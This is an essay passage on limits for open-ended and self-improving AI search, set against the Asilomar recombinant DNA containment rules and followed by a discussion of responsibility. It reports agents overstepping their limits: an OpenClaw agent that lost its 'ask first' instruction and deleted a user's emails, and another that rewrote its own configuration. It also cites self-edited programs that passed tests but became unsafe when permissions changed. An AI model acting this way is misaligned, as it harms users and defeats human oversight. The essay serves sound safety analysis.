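A program can also become unsafe because its surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that must check permission before they act. The original program checks every time. An edited version might save effort by remembering the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes. This version passes all the tests. But when the service later introduces delegated permission, someone further up the chain of delegation can withdraw permission without changing the token, and the edited program will keep acting after they do.

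In one experiment, 22 of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe after a change of this sort, while the original programs still worked correctly. In another, the researchers followed 48 searches that used parts of existing archive-based search systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the system kept choosing programs by their old scores, it retained an unsafe one in 22 of the searches, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When the researchers rescored the archives with up-to-date tests and continued the searches, all 48 ended with a correct program, though separately built tests still found unsafe behaviour in three.

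So an archive can preserve out-of-date verdicts as well as stepping stones. Zhang and colleagues also found that detecting a failure isn't enough. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. A rule that kept the current program when nothing better was available left the unsafe program running in all 14, while going back to the original program restored safety each time. They recommend going back only to a program that passes the current tests, and pausing if there is none. In their main study, this approach still cut running costs by more than 43 per cent on average, excluding the cost of testing.

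These results are encouraging for anyone who already has the right new test. The researchers had one because they introduced the change themselves and supplied tests for it at the same time. The biologist's problem starts earlier, when nobody knows there is anything new to test for.

### What people must know to set a limit

Limits differ in how much people must know before the search begins, and few of them require a description of the result.

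| Limit | What people must know beforehand | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on actions and resources | How a result could get out or do damage | Damage by a route nobody considered |
| A restricted domain | That nothing in the domain can do much harm | A dangerous result in a domain that seemed harmless |
| Review before use | How to recognise harm on seeing the result | Harm from producing the result, or harm that appears later |
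| A stopping rule | Which warning sign to watch for, and how to stop | Harm that comes without the sign |

Limits on what a search can do require the least knowledge of what it will find. A sealed room contains a new airborne bacterium as effectively as a known one. It can't contain a recipe, because a biologist can remember it after she leaves. This limitation matters for AI systems that produce ideas or designs. Hughes and colleagues warn that these could have harmful as well as beneficial uses, and that the danger is greater if the system can act on them immediately.

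An agent should not be able to lose or alter its own limits. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent whose user had told it to ask before acting. When the agent compressed its memory, it lost this instruction and began deleting her emails, and she couldn't stop it remotely. If it had never had permission to delete anything, it couldn't have deleted them even after losing the instruction.

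Limits on computing time or money are easy to set, but they can end a search too early. FunSearch, a program that uses a language model to look for new algorithms, needed about a million attempts to find a useful way of packing items into bins. Someone who had stopped it after 100,000 attempts would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

A restricted domain is safest when, as with AlphaZero, the worst result is a bad move. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search close to behaviour already known to be safe, but this excludes the distant results that make an open-ended search worthwhile. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test called selective discovery, which measures how far a search can go while avoiding harm. A robot would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. This is harder than discarding the crashes afterwards, because the search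 has to predict which untried behaviours will cause one.

If people review results before using them, they don't have to predict what the search will find. But they must be able to recognise harm, and there may be too many results to read. Sheth and colleagues suggest having cheap automatic monitors check everything and pass worrying cases to better reviewers. This saves work, but a danger the monitors don't flag will never reach a reviewer who might recognise it.

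A stopping rule can be as vague as "stop if something happens that we can't explain". In the laboratories Dunbar observed, where more than half the results were unexpected, this rule would have stopped work most days. A narrower rule would interrupt less work, but whoever wrote it would need to know which surprises were dangerous. These limits fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to combine them.

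### Asilomar

Molecular biologists combined several of these limits in the 1970s, after learning how to join DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack was worried about putting such genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

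In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a resistance they lacked, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The following February, 155 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume the work. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that participants agreed almost unanimously to make containment part of every experimental plan.

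Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Expected danger | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new type of organism, but probably no more harmful than before | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
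| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Possibly severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on the way out, treatment of air and waste |

A scientist chose a containment level mostly by where a piece of DNA came from, so she didn't have to know what it would do. Fragments from warm-blooded animals needed at least moderate containment, since they were more likely to include hidden viruses that could infect people. Minimal containment was usually enough for DNA moved between bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature. Once she had studied a fragment properly, she might be able to move it to a lower level.

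Some experiments were still forbidden. For the time being, scientists were not to copy toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that no classification could "anticipate all situations", and described the levels as interim assignments that might be raised or lowered with experience.

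The scientists also planned to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected such bacteria to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude and to improve the methods. If they were right, researchers don't always have to trade safety, speed and novelty against each other.

Philippe Kourilsky, who was at the Asilomar meeting, asked how anyone could find out the real danger "without taking a minimum of risk". Containment let researchers take a small risk first and learn from it. *Trust in Science* points out that some risk remains, because microbes are small, spread easily and multiply quickly. People at Asilomar accepted that risk to find out how much containment they needed.

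The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The guidelines also included a procedure for changing them. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that they started strict and became looser as scientists learned more. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools.

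This delayed the scientists' work by months and then drew them into a political fight they hadn't expected. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, in which legislators debated bills to control laboratories and opponents went to court to stop the research altogether. Distillations reports that when a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether speaking out had been right, he said it had been at the time, but he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. It is hard to say how much of this trouble the limits themselves caused, since people might have been angrier if they had learned about the experiments some other way.

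Berg and Singer write that scientists had done millions of these experiments without incident, and that nobody had documented any hazard to public health from the technology. They helped organise the conference, so they aren't neutral judges of it, but they think the people who said there was no risk were right, and they don't claim that containment prevented a disaster. That makes the precautions look unnecessary in hindsight. But in 1975 nobody had enough evidence to know there was no risk, and precautions that scientists could drop later were a sensible response.

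Asilomar is a less reassuring model for AI systems that change themselves. Biologists could relax the rules because what they learned about a weakened bacterium one year was still broadly true the next. Zhang and colleagues' edited programs passed their tests but became unsafe when the permission rules changed, and Benson-Tilsen expects experience with a growing mind to go out of date in a similar way. People overseeing such a system may have to tighten limits as often as they relax them, and there are few examples of tightening in the years after Asilomar.

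Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Berg and Singer complain that regulators in 1995 still set stricter requirements for plants with a few known changes to their DNA than for conventionally bred plants with unknown ones. Judging plants by how they were made was reasonable when nobody knew much about the products, but by 1995 regulators could have examined the plants.

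### Who answers for the result

At Asilomar, scientists accepted duties that they could keep or break before anyone knew what an experiment would produce. Berg and colleagues wanted the head of each laboratory to warn staff about possible dangers before an experiment began, and they wanted every investigator to consider whether her own experiment needed more containment than the guidelines suggested. If a biologist leaves a flask open and a new bacterium escapes, she is responsible for leaving it open, even though she didn't intend to make the bacterium and couldn't have described it beforehand.

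Even if nobody could have foreseen that bacterium, she was looking for something new, so she could foresee that the flask might contain something unexpected, and that was a good reason to close it. She didn't intend the harm, but she took a risk with other people's safety that she could easily have avoided.

She is also responsible for what she does after she notices something wrong. Buchner deserves credit for discovering fermentation without cells because he saw that the result mattered and followed it up, even though he was looking for something else. By the same reasoning, someone who sees signs of harm and carries on deserves blame. This would apply to an operator who adopted Zhang and colleagues' rule of keeping the current program when everything fails, since she couldn't claim ignorance once the tests had failed.

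The case is harder if she closes the flask and follows every rule, but the bacterium escapes through a flaw nobody knew about. It seems wrong to blame her, but her neighbours may still have a fair claim on her, because she chose to run a search that exposed them to a risk they hadn't accepted. Most people would think the same of someone whose tiger escaped from a well-made cage.

But if she alone had to pay for every accident, she would do less research than would be good for everyone, because other people get much of the benefit from discoveries she didn't plan. When a government funds research for the sake of such benefits, it seems fair for it to share the cost of the accidents. This would compensate the neighbours without wrongly blaming her.

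Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI makes responsibility harder to assign, because nobody designed or foresaw the results, and they call for new legal frameworks. But the biologist's case suggests that people can be responsible for a result they didn't foresee. The greater difficulty may be working out who did what, since the developers, the users and the agent may all have changed the system.

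In one reported case, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The user is partly responsible if she knew the agent could do this and didn't check, but the developers are mostly responsible if they let it edit the file without telling her.
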